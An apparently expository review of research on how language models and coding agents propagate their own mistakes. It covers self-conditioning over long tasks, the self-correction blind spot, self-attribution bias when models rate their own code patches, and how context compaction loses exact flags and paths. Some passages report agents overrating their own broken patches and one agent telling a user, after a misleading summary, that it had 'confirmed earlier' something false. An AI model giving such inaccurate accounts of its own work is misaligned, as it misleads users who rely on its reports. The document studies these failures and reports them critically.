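Most of the models Sinha and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on the first turn but did much worse over many turns. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. To find out why, they wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so long context alone lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted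 errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also dropped as the planted errors increased. One plausible reason is that training on text prediction rewards a model for continuing whatever pattern it sees, so a long run of wrong sums makes another wrong sum likely.

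Thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, removed the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, and the harness removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. The models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

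Thinking does not necessarily protect a coding agent from its own earlier text. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 used a medium level of reasoning and still kept the invented Vico paths. A model asked to revise its code has good reason to look back at it, whereas the sum task needs only the last total.

Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at each turn and recompute the whole sum if necessary, but this had limited benefit. Gemma 3 models improved in the early turns, but the extra text filled their context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely changed and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Models also have trouble noticing errors in their own text, which makes such prompts a weak safeguard.

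Shortening the history worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it saw only its most recent turns, because fewer of its errors were in view. Shortening suits this task unusually well, since the latest total contains everything the model needs. In a coding session, it would remove correct commands along with the mistakes.

### A counter that stays wrong

A model can keep repeating an error in its history even when it makes no new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a long series of ledger records with thinking switched off. Each reply began with a count of the records so far, so the model only had to add one to the previous count. When its history was left unedited, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then edited one of the model's own lines around step 100 to make the count ten too high. In all 20 runs,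 the model carried the error forward and never corrected it.

Under the scoring used by Sinha and colleagues, all those later counts would be correct, because each is one more than the last. The equivalent for a coding agent is copying a wrong learning rate exactly from a plan to a README and then to a changelog.

When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. A harder test inserted irrelevant text before every message, which made the counter fail in 15 of 20 runs. Adding the reminder each time prevented every failure, while neutral text of the same length left 19 of 20 runs with errors. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable, as only four of the 15 runs that received one recovered within a step and then stayed correct for at least five steps, through to the end.

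The model carried the altered value forward partly because its instructions told it to keep the count going. The reminders also came from the experimenter, who always knew the true number, and Serval notes that a real system would need a source it could trust. The log is such a source for commands an agent has already run. The harness could insert the exact training command from the log just before the agent writes the README, but these experiments didn't test that.

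A correct history doesn't guarantee correct details, as *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulated dialogues with pilots. Under one overloaded prompt, a model given its own earlier replies answered "Roger" three times in a row and failed to hand an aircraft over to the next facility. When the researchers replaced those replies with the real controller's, it gave the right instruction. With simpler prompts, the two histories worked equally well. But the real replies contained wind and pressure readings, and models given them copied the format and added readings with invented values.

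### How errors could compound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, give a simple formula for errors that feed on earlier errors. Let *q* be the chance of an error at a step when everything before it is correct, and let *c* be the amount that each earlier error adds to that chance. The chance of an error at step *t* is then

```
q_t = q + c · (q_1 + q_2 + … + q_(t−1))
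```

Moving on by one step adds *c* times the latest error probability, so each step multiplies the chance by 1 + *c*:

```
q_t = q · (1 + c)^(t−1)
```

With *q* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.1, the chance of an error is 1% at step 1, 1.1% at step 2, 2.4% at step 10 and about 6% at step 20. The expected number of errors over the 20 steps is 0.57, compared with 0.20 if the rate stayed at 1%. The chance of finishing all 20 steps without an error is 82% in both cases, because the rate rises only after a first error. On this account, an agent gains most from catching the first error before later steps build on it.

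Liu and colleagues offered the formula as a qualitative approximation and did not fit it to data. It assumes that all steps are equally difficult and that every error stays in the context, uncorrected, with its full effect. With these numbers it gives a probability above 100% from step 50, so it can't hold for a long session. The running-sum experiment supports the direction of the effect, but not this curve or any value of *c*.

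### When tool results can correct the history

A coding agent differs from the models in most of these experiments because the harness keeps adding text that the model didn't write. If the agent copies a path that doesn't exist, the next file read returns an error, whereas a wrong running sum produces no error. Tool results help much less with mistakes that don't cause errors, such as the README's wrong learning rate.

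Agents appear to get stuck on their own errors even with feedback. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on a mistake. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are judgements about runs that had already failed, and the researchers didn't alter the histories to test the cause.

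*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested the effect of a failed call more directly, in agents built on small models. After a tool call failed, the models wrote exactly the same call again in 19% of cases, although they had not chosen it in any of those cases before the attempt. The main cause was the presence of the call in the context, and the wording of the error message made little difference. In a program repair test, a Python error report made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but this effect was weaker than their tendency to copy it. Larger models may well respond better to error messages.

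Feedback can also prompt a model to change its code without fixing the error. Huang and colleagues reproduce a WildChat conversation in which a user repeatedly ran GPT-4's code for a genetic algorithm and reported the results. The population should have stayed at ten, but it came out at two, then eight, then two again. GPT-4 kept rearranging the same two variables in its previous patch and never examined the function that produced the offspring. The user eventually gave up and asked for a summary to take into a new chat.

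An agent's history can help it too. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error without help recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5% of errors of a different type. This gap doesn't prove that the agents learned from the earlier recovery, since some types of error may be easier to fix, but it is a reason to be careful about deleting all failed attempts.

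Agents that lose their history may also repeat what they have already tried. *DeLoop* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on coding tasks with either its full history or a summary of it, and counted loops, in which the agent repeats an earlier action and gets the same result. At least one loop occurred in 29.0% of tasks with the full history and 57.3% with summaries.

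## Why models miss errors in their own text: the self-correction experiments

An agent that has written a wrong flag into its plan can still keep it out of the README if it notices the mistake when rereading the plan. Whether it notices depends partly on whose text contains the mistake. Many language models will correct an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own reply.

### The same error in two places

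*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct errors in their own replies and in user messages, using errors the models did not make. In one of the simplest cases, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the wrong answer is "The answer is 3." For an internal error, Tsui puts that sentence at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. For an external error, Tsui puts it after the question in the user's message, and the model starts a new reply. In the published example, the model ends its turn without comment when the error is internal, but explains that the answer is 2 when the error is external.

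A model that fixes the external error evidently knows enough to fix it, so its failure on the internal one needs another explanation. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with internal error) / (accuracy with external error)
```

Accuracy here is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On maths word problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. A model with equal accuracy in both cases would have a blind spot of zero.

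The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 word problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning mistake, and 448 harder problems with wrong solutions produced by a language model. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, none of them in a reasoning mode. Few closed models let users write the beginning of a reply, but Tsui could test two that do.

| Blind spot | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder problems | Average |
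|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7% | 62.9% | 78.9% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.2% | 32.8% | 34.4% | 41.4% |

Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply, so difficulty doesn't explain these figures.

Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can look large even when the difference in accuracy is small. On the harder problems Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 89%, but it solved only 18.1% of them even with the error in the user's message. Moving the error from the user's message to the model's own reply also changes the task, because the model has to interrupt itself instead of beginning a fresh reply. Tsui accepts this and makes claims only about conversational role, not authorship.

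### "Wait" and the training data

Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong text cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the word problems, the fourteen models' accuracy with internal errors rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they reached with external errors. Adding "But" or "However" instead raised it to about 60%. The models could evidently make most of these corrections once an added word prompted them to start.

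All the inserted answers were wrong, so reconsidering could only help the model. In real work most commands are right, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites earlier research in which self-correction turned right answers into wrong ones. The experiments therefore don't show that agents should add "Wait" after every command.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used to turn a base model into an assistant. People write and prefer polished answers, so these examples rarely include a reply that makes a mistake and then corrects it. In five common collections of such examples, the median example contains no correction words ("Wait", "However", "Hmm" and a few others). In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 respectively, partly because reasoning traces are long.

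A training experiment supports the explanation more strongly. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. Its accuracy on word problems with internal errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces were not about maths, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more arithmetic. Its accuracy with external errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which explains a small part of the improvement in the ratio of internal to external accuracy.

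The model's activations also differ depending on where the error is. When Tsui shifted them towards the pattern for external errors, Llama's accuracy on internal errors rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The word "Wait" barely moves the activations in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

### Moving the claim to another speaker

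In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the speaker's label from the effect of drawing attention to the error. They planted a false step in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to audit its work. In some runs they also repeated the claim, byte for byte, as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. The score is the share of runs in which the model explicitly called the claim wrong.

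| Where the claim appeared | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's own reasoning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Also in a user message | 43.3% | 60.0% |
| Also in a tool result | 43.3% | 3.3% |
| Also in a memory entry | 70.0% | 86.7% |

Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the score by only 6.7 points, so most of the gain came from the label. Qwen's score fell to 3.3% when the prompt included a general warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors.

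The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false step, and when Chen and colleagues scored only the final answers, relabelling made no significant difference. For a coding agent, a silent correction is better than none, but the error stays in the earlier text. The agent might write the correct flag, `--lr`, in the README but leave `--learning-rate` in its plan, and could copy it from there later.

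Each setting had only thirty problems, all chosen because the model had failed to correct the planted error unprompted, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in normal use. The tests also didn't include code. Llama's 3.3% for tool results is a particular reason for caution, because most outside text in a coding session comes from tools.

### A formal account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to derive the blind spot mathematically in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state, and combine the effect of all later steps on that disturbance into one matrix, F. The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Applying F repeatedly shrinks any disturbance toward zero if ρ is below 1, and makes some disturbances grow if ρ is above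 1. Their main theorem is that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- No single step can magnify a disturbance without limit.
- Each step adds a smooth (differentiable) update to the previous state.
- The largest eigenvalue of F occurs only once.

A fourth assumption limits the size of training updates and matters only for a separate result about reinforcement learning.

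These assumptions don't mention who wrote the text. The proof introduces that distinction by treating the model's own error as a disturbance to its internal state and a user's error as fixed text. The theory therefore assumes the asymmetry it is meant to explain. The proof's distinction is also absent from Tsui's experiment, in which the experimenter inserted both errors as fixed text.

The account of "Wait" has worse problems. Petrova and Vejsiu give each correction word a strength κ between 0 and 1 and state that it works if and only if

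```
κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)
```

They derive the opposite inequality, with κ below this value, and then reverse it. The threshold also fails where it is needed. They estimate ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which makes the threshold −0.13, so every possible word would pass. They concede that the threshold is vacuous when ρ is at least 1, and they illustrate it with ρ = 0.95, where, by their own theorem, there is no blind spot to remove.

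The paper's measurements add little. It reports a blind spot of 64.5% across four models, the same as Tsui's average for fourteen, but its figures for the individual models (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average about 36%. The 6.9% it reports after adding "Wait" equals 64.5% reduced by 89.3%. The paper restates the earlier findings in terms of linear algebra, and the training-data explanation is still better supported.

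### Errors that models really make

The 64.5% figure applies to planted errors and doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own wrong solution as if a user had written it. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. The rest are ambiguous, but the model probably lacked the ability to fix many of them in anyone's text.

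Stronger models make fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which measures error detection and correction separately, found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one.

Exact flags often fall into this harder group, because rereading a plan can't show whether `train.py` accepts `--lr`, whoever wrote the plan.

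### Telling its own words from given ones

Models may overlook their own errors because they lose track of what they wrote. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested the ability to keep track on its own. Psychologists use "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell a memory of something perceived from a memory of something imagined. Six open models worked through pairs of words. For some pairs, the model had to copy a second word that the experimenters supplied, and for others it had to invent one. It then had to say whether it had copied or invented the word.

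When asked immediately, every model recognised 100% of the words it had invented. The models tended to claim words as their own, which makes this weaker evidence of recognition, since a model that always claimed them would also score 100%. Results for the supplied words varied more. Llama 3.3 70B identified 94.4% of them when the whole task was in one prompt and 100% when the experimenters split it over four turns.

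In most mistakes on supplied words, the model had misread the pair and written a different word before the question about its source. It then labelled that word as its own, which was arguably correct. Once Ranjan and colleagues allowed for misreadings, their statistical model predicted an accuracy of at least 90% for every language model.

Gemma 3 12B was an exception in the four-turn version. With everything in one prompt, it copied only 53 of 144 supplied words correctly but gave the right source for all 53. Over four turns, it copied 129 correctly but gave the right source for only 53.5% of them, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

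In a second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before being asked about the source of any word. Without feedback, they now correctly identified the source of 76.3% of the supplied words but only 38.5% of their own. Most could barely tell the two apart and had switched to answering "supplied" by default, though Llama 3.3 70B still distinguished them well. Misreading no longer explained the failures, since accuracy was only 79.1% even on supplied words the models had copied correctly.

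Telling the models after each response whether they were right brought both averages to about 57%, but it also caused more misreadings, and Gemma 3 12B began giving systematically reversed answers. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at their software's default. If the longer conversations exceeded it, the models would have lost access to the early words and had to guess.

These experiments tested older models on word lists, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to coding agents. People can check the harness's log to see whether an agent invented a flag or read it in a file, instead of asking the agent forty turns later.

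### Who wrote it and whether it is right

The reality-monitoring test measures only whether a model knows where a word came from, since the word pairs themselves can't be wrong. The self-correction test measures whether the model fixes an error, not whether it knows who wrote it. An agent could do perfectly on either test and fail the other. An agent that remembers writing `--learning-rate` in its plan still doesn't know whether the script accepts that flag, and a flag supplied by the user could also be a typo.

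Models also respond differently to their own text without having to identify it as theirs. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models are more certain about what comes next when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. Llama-3.1-70B could often tell when asked whether someone had inserted the start of its answer, but it relied on a separate internal mechanism. Such explicit judgements can depend on superficial cues. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models' claims to have written a coding transcript depended partly on formatting and on whether the task had succeeded.

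### Reasoning models and coding agents

Reasoning largely removes the blind spot for planted errors. Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% accuracy on internal errors with thinking off and 89.4% with it on. A Llama 70B model trained on reasoning traces did slightly better with internal errors than with external ones on two of the three problem sets. Chen and colleagues also found little room for improvement in most of the reasoning models they tested, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged every planted error wherever it appeared. The 64.5% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to current agents that reason before they act.

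Models' bias in judging their own code has proved more persistent. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate how likely each patch was to be correct, then compared the ratings with the test results. When models rated patches in a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen working patch had a 0.99 chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. That chance fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the conversation where it had written it, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. The drop came mainly from models rating broken patches too highly.

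More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias seems to come from the surrounding conversation rather than from knowing who wrote the code. This supports reviewing code in a new session, as *Cross-Context Review* proposes, although that paper doesn't measure the blind spot. Khullar and colleagues tested single patches rather than long sessions, and 0.99 is surprisingly high for a reviewer that only reads the code, so the drop could be larger or smaller in other settings.

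Coding agents do recover from many mistakes as they work. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined runs of command-line coding agents and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Recovery depended less on whether an error was visible than on whether the agent acted on it. But the study counted errors of any kind and didn't compare errors in an agent's own text with errors in other people's. A direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would put the same wrong flag in the agent's plan in some runs and in the user's request in others, then count how often the agent opens the help text before using the flag.

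## What happens to exact commands and paths when a session is summarised

Compaction removes many of the commands and paths that an agent could have copied or reread. The agent then works from whatever version of a flag, such as `--lr 3e-4`, the harness has left in the context.

### How a harness compacts a session

Codex shows the usual procedure, which Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe from its source code:

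1. The harness counts the tokens in the context and compares the total with a threshold somewhat below the model's limit.
2. Once the total crosses the threshold, the harness sends the whole history to the model, with a fixed prompt asking for a summary.
3. The summary replaces the history, and the agent carries on from there.

Other harnesses summarise sessions differently. Rombaut found in the code of OpenCode, an open-source agent, that it first removes tool results older than the latest 40,000 tokens and only then asks for a summary. Cline, also open-source, lets the model decide when to compact.

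According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests, the main technical concepts, the files involved with important snippets, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and the current work. It drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. The list has no separate entry for commands, so a command survives only if the model treats it as important enough to include.

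The training command from the README example might go through two compactions like this:

| Stage | What the context contains |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | `python train.py --lr 3e-4 --out runs/a7` |
| After one compaction | "Trained the model with a learning rate of 3e-4. Results are in `runs/a7`." |
| After two compactions | "Trained the baseline model. Results are in `runs/`." |

Both summaries are true. After the first, the agent knows the value and the folder but has to recall or look up how the script spells the flag. After the second, it has to look up the value, the folder and the flag.

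The second summary is worse because the model writes it from the first, with the original call no longer in the context. The harness usually still has the full history on disk and could summarise that instead, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that Claude Fable 5 would take about 26 minutes and cost $13 to read 800,000 tokens of history and write a 100,000-token summary. Doing this for every request would make a harness unusable, so the common agents build each summary on the previous one. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

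### A summary written before the question

Even a perfect summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as a game in which one player reads the history and writes a summary of at most *B* bits. A second player then gets a question and answers it from the summary alone. They prove that the smallest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so in one-way communication. In that well-studied problem, Alice has some data, Bob has a question about it, and only Alice may send a message. The proof is short because any method of writing and reading summaries is also a method for Alice and Bob, and the reverse. Decades of results about how long Alice's message must be therefore apply to compaction.

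Suppose an agent has done *n* training runs and saved each in a folder with a random name, such as `runs/4f9c21ab`. Each name carries *m* bits of information and gives no clue to the others. There are 2^(*nm*) possible lists of names, but a summary of *B* bits can take at most 2^*B* forms. If *B* is smaller than *nm*, at least two lists must produce the same summary. Those lists give different folders for at least one run. If the user asks for that run's folder, an agent relying on the summary will give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

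Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, shows how often the agent must be wrong if the user picks a run at random:

```
share of wrong answers  ≥  1 − B/(n·m) − 1/m
```

With 1,000 runs and names of eight hexadecimal digits, *m* is 32 and the full list needs 32,000 bits. A summary with room for 8,000 bits can hold 250 names exactly, and the agent will be wrong about the other 750, or 75% of the time. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 71.9%, so no encoding could do much better. If it had been clear in advance which run the user would ask about, 32 bits would have been enough. If the folders had been named `runs/1` to `runs/1000`, one sentence could have described them all.

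This limit applies to an agent that answers from its summary alone. A coding agent that reaches the limit has to look something up, but it need not fail, because it can list the folder or search the log. Most sessions contain far fewer than 1,000 random names, but line numbers, error messages, flags and values also take up space in the summary.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested a real summariser, Anthropic's compaction service. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8, and said in the prompt that the model would later be asked only whether a given address was in the list. After compaction, it was wrong 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the time in three trials of 200 questions each, no better than guessing. With the full list still in its context, it was wrong 2% of the time.

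The size of the summaries only partly explains this result. They were about 1,800 characters long, and a Bloom filter of that size, a compact data structure for testing membership, would have been wrong on only about a third of the questions. Opus instead wrote that it couldn't store the addresses individually. It gave a good description of the kinds of address in the list, such as PayPal phishing pages and hockey sites, but this was useless for questions about exact strings.

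### CliffCompaction

A harness can also keep exact excerpts and drop everything else, without asking a model to write anything. In theory, this can't beat the best possible summary of the same length, because a summary could consist of the same excerpts. In practice, models paraphrase. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFFCOMPACTION*, test a method that never rewords. When the context reaches its limit, the harness does the following:

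1. It keeps the system prompt, the task description and the most recent turns in full.
2. It cuts each of the agent's older thoughts to 300 characters.
3. It cuts each older tool call to a signature, normally the first 150 characters.
4. It keeps older tool results of up to 500 characters and drops longer ones.
5. It throws away the excerpts from the previous compaction.

Because of the last step, the harness never compacts the same text twice. If L(t) is the text added since the previous compaction and C(t) is the set of excerpts taken from it, then:

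```
before compaction t:   C(t−1) + L(t)
after compaction t:    C(t) + new text
```

The training command is 39 characters long, so it survives the first compaction unchanged. It disappears at the second unless the agent has typed it again before then. Nguyen and colleagues accept this loss of older material in return for excerpts that no model has altered. They argue that some of the older knowledge survives indirectly, because it shaped what the agent did next.

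An exact excerpt can still mislead if it is incomplete. A longer version of the training command shows how:

```
python train.py --data /mnt/shared/datasets/imagenet-21k/shards --model vit-large-patch16 --batch-size 256 --epochs 90 --warmup-steps 10000 --seed 123 --lr 3e-4 --out runs/a7
```

The first 150 characters end after `--seed 123`. The shortened command looks complete, and it will run if the script has defaults for the two missing flags. It would then train at the wrong learning rate and save the results somewhere else. Nguyen and colleagues describe no marker to show where the harness cut the command. They keep the start because long calls usually consist of a short command followed by the contents of a file. That rule suits most calls, but not a training command with many flags. Their version for OpenHands limits terminal commands to 120 characters.

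They also point out that an agent can recover a dropped result by repeating the call. This works well for reading a file that hasn't changed since, but repeating a six-hour training run to recover its output is much less practical.

### Excerpts against summaries on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench is a set of difficult command-line tasks for agents. Nguyen and colleagues ran the model Kimi K2.6 on version 2.0 in the benchmark's standard harness, first with the harness's own summaries and then with CliffCompaction. The table gives the average share of tasks solved and the cost per task.

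| Context limit | Summaries | CliffCompaction |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 58.4%, $0.24 | 61.4%, $0.24 |
| 16,000 tokens | 55.5%, $0.26 | 61.4%, $0.19 |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0%, $0.60 | 50.0%, $0.25 |

Without compaction, the agent solved 59.2% of tasks at $0.40 per task. The difference at 32,000 tokens is within the variation between runs. At 16,000 it is clearer, though it amounts to about five of the 89 tasks. Summaries cost so much at 8,000 tokens because smaller limits trigger compaction more often and each summary needs another model call.

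The result also held in Claude Code, which Nguyen and colleagues ran with the model GLM 5.3 Flash on version 2.1 of the benchmark. With contexts of about 45,000 tokens, the agent solved 76.7% of tasks with CliffCompaction and 71.0% with Claude Code's own summaries.

The gap between the two methods was much smaller on longer work. In KernelBench, an agent has to speed up code for graphics processors, and a single session in these tests could exceed a million tokens. After 400 steps, agents with CliffCompaction had made the code 3.58 times as fast, compared with 3.47 times for agents with summaries, at almost the same cost. If errors built up badly through summaries of summaries, a large gap should have appeared here. Perhaps the exact history matters less in this task because the current code is on disk and the agent can measure its speed again at any time.

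### Who goes back to the file

An agent that has lost the exact text of a file can open the file again. To see how often agents do this, Nguyen and colleagues compared four methods on SWE-bench Verified, using Kimi K2.7 and a limit of 16,000 tokens. With its full history, the agent took 36.71 steps per task and reopened files it had already read 10.90 times. Every method of compaction raised the number of re-reads:

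| Method | Extra re-reads per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | +2.35 | 70.3% |
| Sliding window (drop the oldest turns) | +3.80 | 72.8% |
| Clear old tool results, then summarise if necessary | +4.68 | 71.0% |
| CliffCompaction | +5.04 | 71.3% |

Agents with summaries also took 1.26 more steps per task than agents with the full history, while agents using each of the other methods took more than four extra steps. Agents with summaries were the only group to open fewer new files, with 0.68 fewer per task. In all four groups, agents spent fewer steps on editing and testing.

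Nguyen and colleagues think the summaries gave the agents false confidence. An agent that needs a tool result fetches the text again if it is visibly missing, but not if a summary has replaced it with a plausible paraphrase.

But a good summary would also reduce re-reading, because it would contain what the agent needs. On that view, the 2.35 extra re-reads are a saving, and some of CliffCompaction's 5.04 are unnecessary. The count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it doesn't show whether the agent needed the text it reopened or the text it left closed.

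The success rates slightly support Nguyen and colleagues. The agents with summaries solved the fewest tasks, though they should have solved as many as the others if they had skipped only unnecessary reads. The same happened with a second model, GLM 5.2, which solved 70.3% of tasks with summaries and 72.6% with CliffCompaction. However, these differences are small, and a summary can hurt an agent in other ways, for example by leaving out what it has already tried. The drop in new files opened also gives some support, because a summary of what the agent has read can't replace a file it has never opened, although it might help the agent find the right place sooner.

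KernelBench gives the rival explanation more support. Agents with summaries made 91.8 reads per problem, against 102.7 with CliffCompaction, and ended with nearly the same speedup. But they needed more attempts, writing 136 versions of the code on average instead of 116. The planted-flag test suggested earlier could help decide between the two explanations if some summaries contained the wrong flag and others the right one.

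### What agents believe about a summary

In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) came closer to such a test because they could read an agent's reasoning after a summary had misled it. They started from a real session in Pi, an open-source harness, where the model Qwen3.8-27B was trying to clean up text that users copied from the terminal with the mouse. The agent had worked out that an extension could intercept Pi's copy function, and had decided to build one. The harness compacted the session before the agent wrote any code, and the agent then told the user that such an extension was impossible.

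Woolford and Suzuki repeatedly restarted the session from just before the compaction, changing only the compaction method. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, but in only 13 of 35 with Pi's standard summary and 12 of 35 with pi-vcc, a tool that shortens the record without using a model. It kept to the plan in 24 of 35 runs with transparent-compact-pi, which Woolford designed. This tool keeps the agent's visible messages word for word and reduces each tool call to a signature. It also tells the agent what it has removed, warns that earlier statements are unverified claims, and lets the agent retrieve the missing parts.

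The summariser got the central point wrong in 26 of the 35 standard summaries. It flatly denied that an extension could do what the agent had planned, although the agent had already found a way. Agents then treated this claim as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that no suitable interface existed. Twelve agents doubted a claim in the summary and checked it, but the claim was nearly always about trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle. In the relabelling experiments described earlier, models challenged a false claim more readily when it came from outside their own reasoning. These agents may have been less likely to challenge the summariser's claims because they treated them as their own.

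The file with Pi's copy code was still on disk, and agents reopened it about as often with the standard summary (26 of 35 runs) as with transparent-compact-pi (27 of 35), so the standard summary didn't seem to keep them away from the source. After reopening the file, agents kept to the plan in 23 of the 27 runs with transparent-compact-pi, but in only 13 of the 26 with the standard summary. Agents that had lost the plan read the same lines and often concluded that it couldn't work. A flag leaves less room for interpretation, because an agent that opens `train.py` will find `--lr` whatever it believed beforehand. For exact strings, the main question is therefore still whether the agent opens the file.

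This is one session with one decision, and in Qwen's runs a strongly negative summary didn't clearly predict failure. The effect was larger with GPT-6.1 Terra. With that model, the agent kept to the plan in none of 20 runs using the standard summary, and in 14 of 20 using a version of transparent-compact-pi that couldn't retrieve the agent's earlier reasoning.

Telling agents about the compaction seems to affect what they look up more than whether they succeed. When Woolford and Suzuki removed the explanations but kept the retained record and the retrieval tool, the agent kept to its plan in 20 of 35 runs instead of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. But it used the retrieval tool in 16 runs instead of 26, and never asked about its earlier design decisions. In both versions, most of the 37 requests were for exact tool output that the harness had removed (29 with the explanations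 and 33 without). Agents often ask for such text, at least when they know it is missing and have a tool to fetch it.

Harnesses differ in how much information they give the agent about the summary. Pi notifies the agent that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. Claude Code's message, as Woolford and Suzuki saw it in November 2026, also includes a warning that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. It then includes a request to continue "as if the break never happened", which somewhat discourages the agent from checking the transcript.

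### Gemini CLI's second look

The best time to check a summary is before the harness discards the history. Of the 13 harnesses whose code Rombaut examined, only Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, checks the summary at that point. After the model writes a summary, the harness prompts it to check whether it left out any technical details, file paths, tool results or user constraints. If it did, the model writes an improved version, which the harness uses instead.

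The model still has the history in view at this point, so it can compare `--learning-rate` in the summary with `--lr` in the original call, which it couldn't do later from the summary alone. But the prompt asks mainly about omissions, not errors such as a misspelled flag. The model is also judging its own text, and the self-correction experiments give some reason to distrust that judgment. Checking doesn't make room for details that don't fit, or show which of them the agent will need. Rombaut studied the code but didn't measure performance, so the number of errors the check catches is unknown.

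A program could do part of this job more reliably by extracting every path and command from the summary and searching for each one in the log. This would catch any that the model had altered or invented, but not any that the summary left out.

### What Claude Code reloads from disk

Claude Code restores some exact text after compaction by reading it again. The harness reloads the system prompt, the main CLAUDE.md instruction file and the agent's saved notes. According to Anthropic, it also rereads up to five files that the agent read or edited in the session, choosing those modified most recently. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only its path.

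Rules that apply to particular folders, and CLAUDE.md files inside subfolders, don't come back this way. They entered the history when the agent worked on a matching file, so the model summarises them with everything else. A build command in a subfolder's CLAUDE.md can therefore drop out of the context during a session, even though the file hasn't changed. Anthropic advises users to move any rule that must survive summarisation into the main CLAUDE.md.

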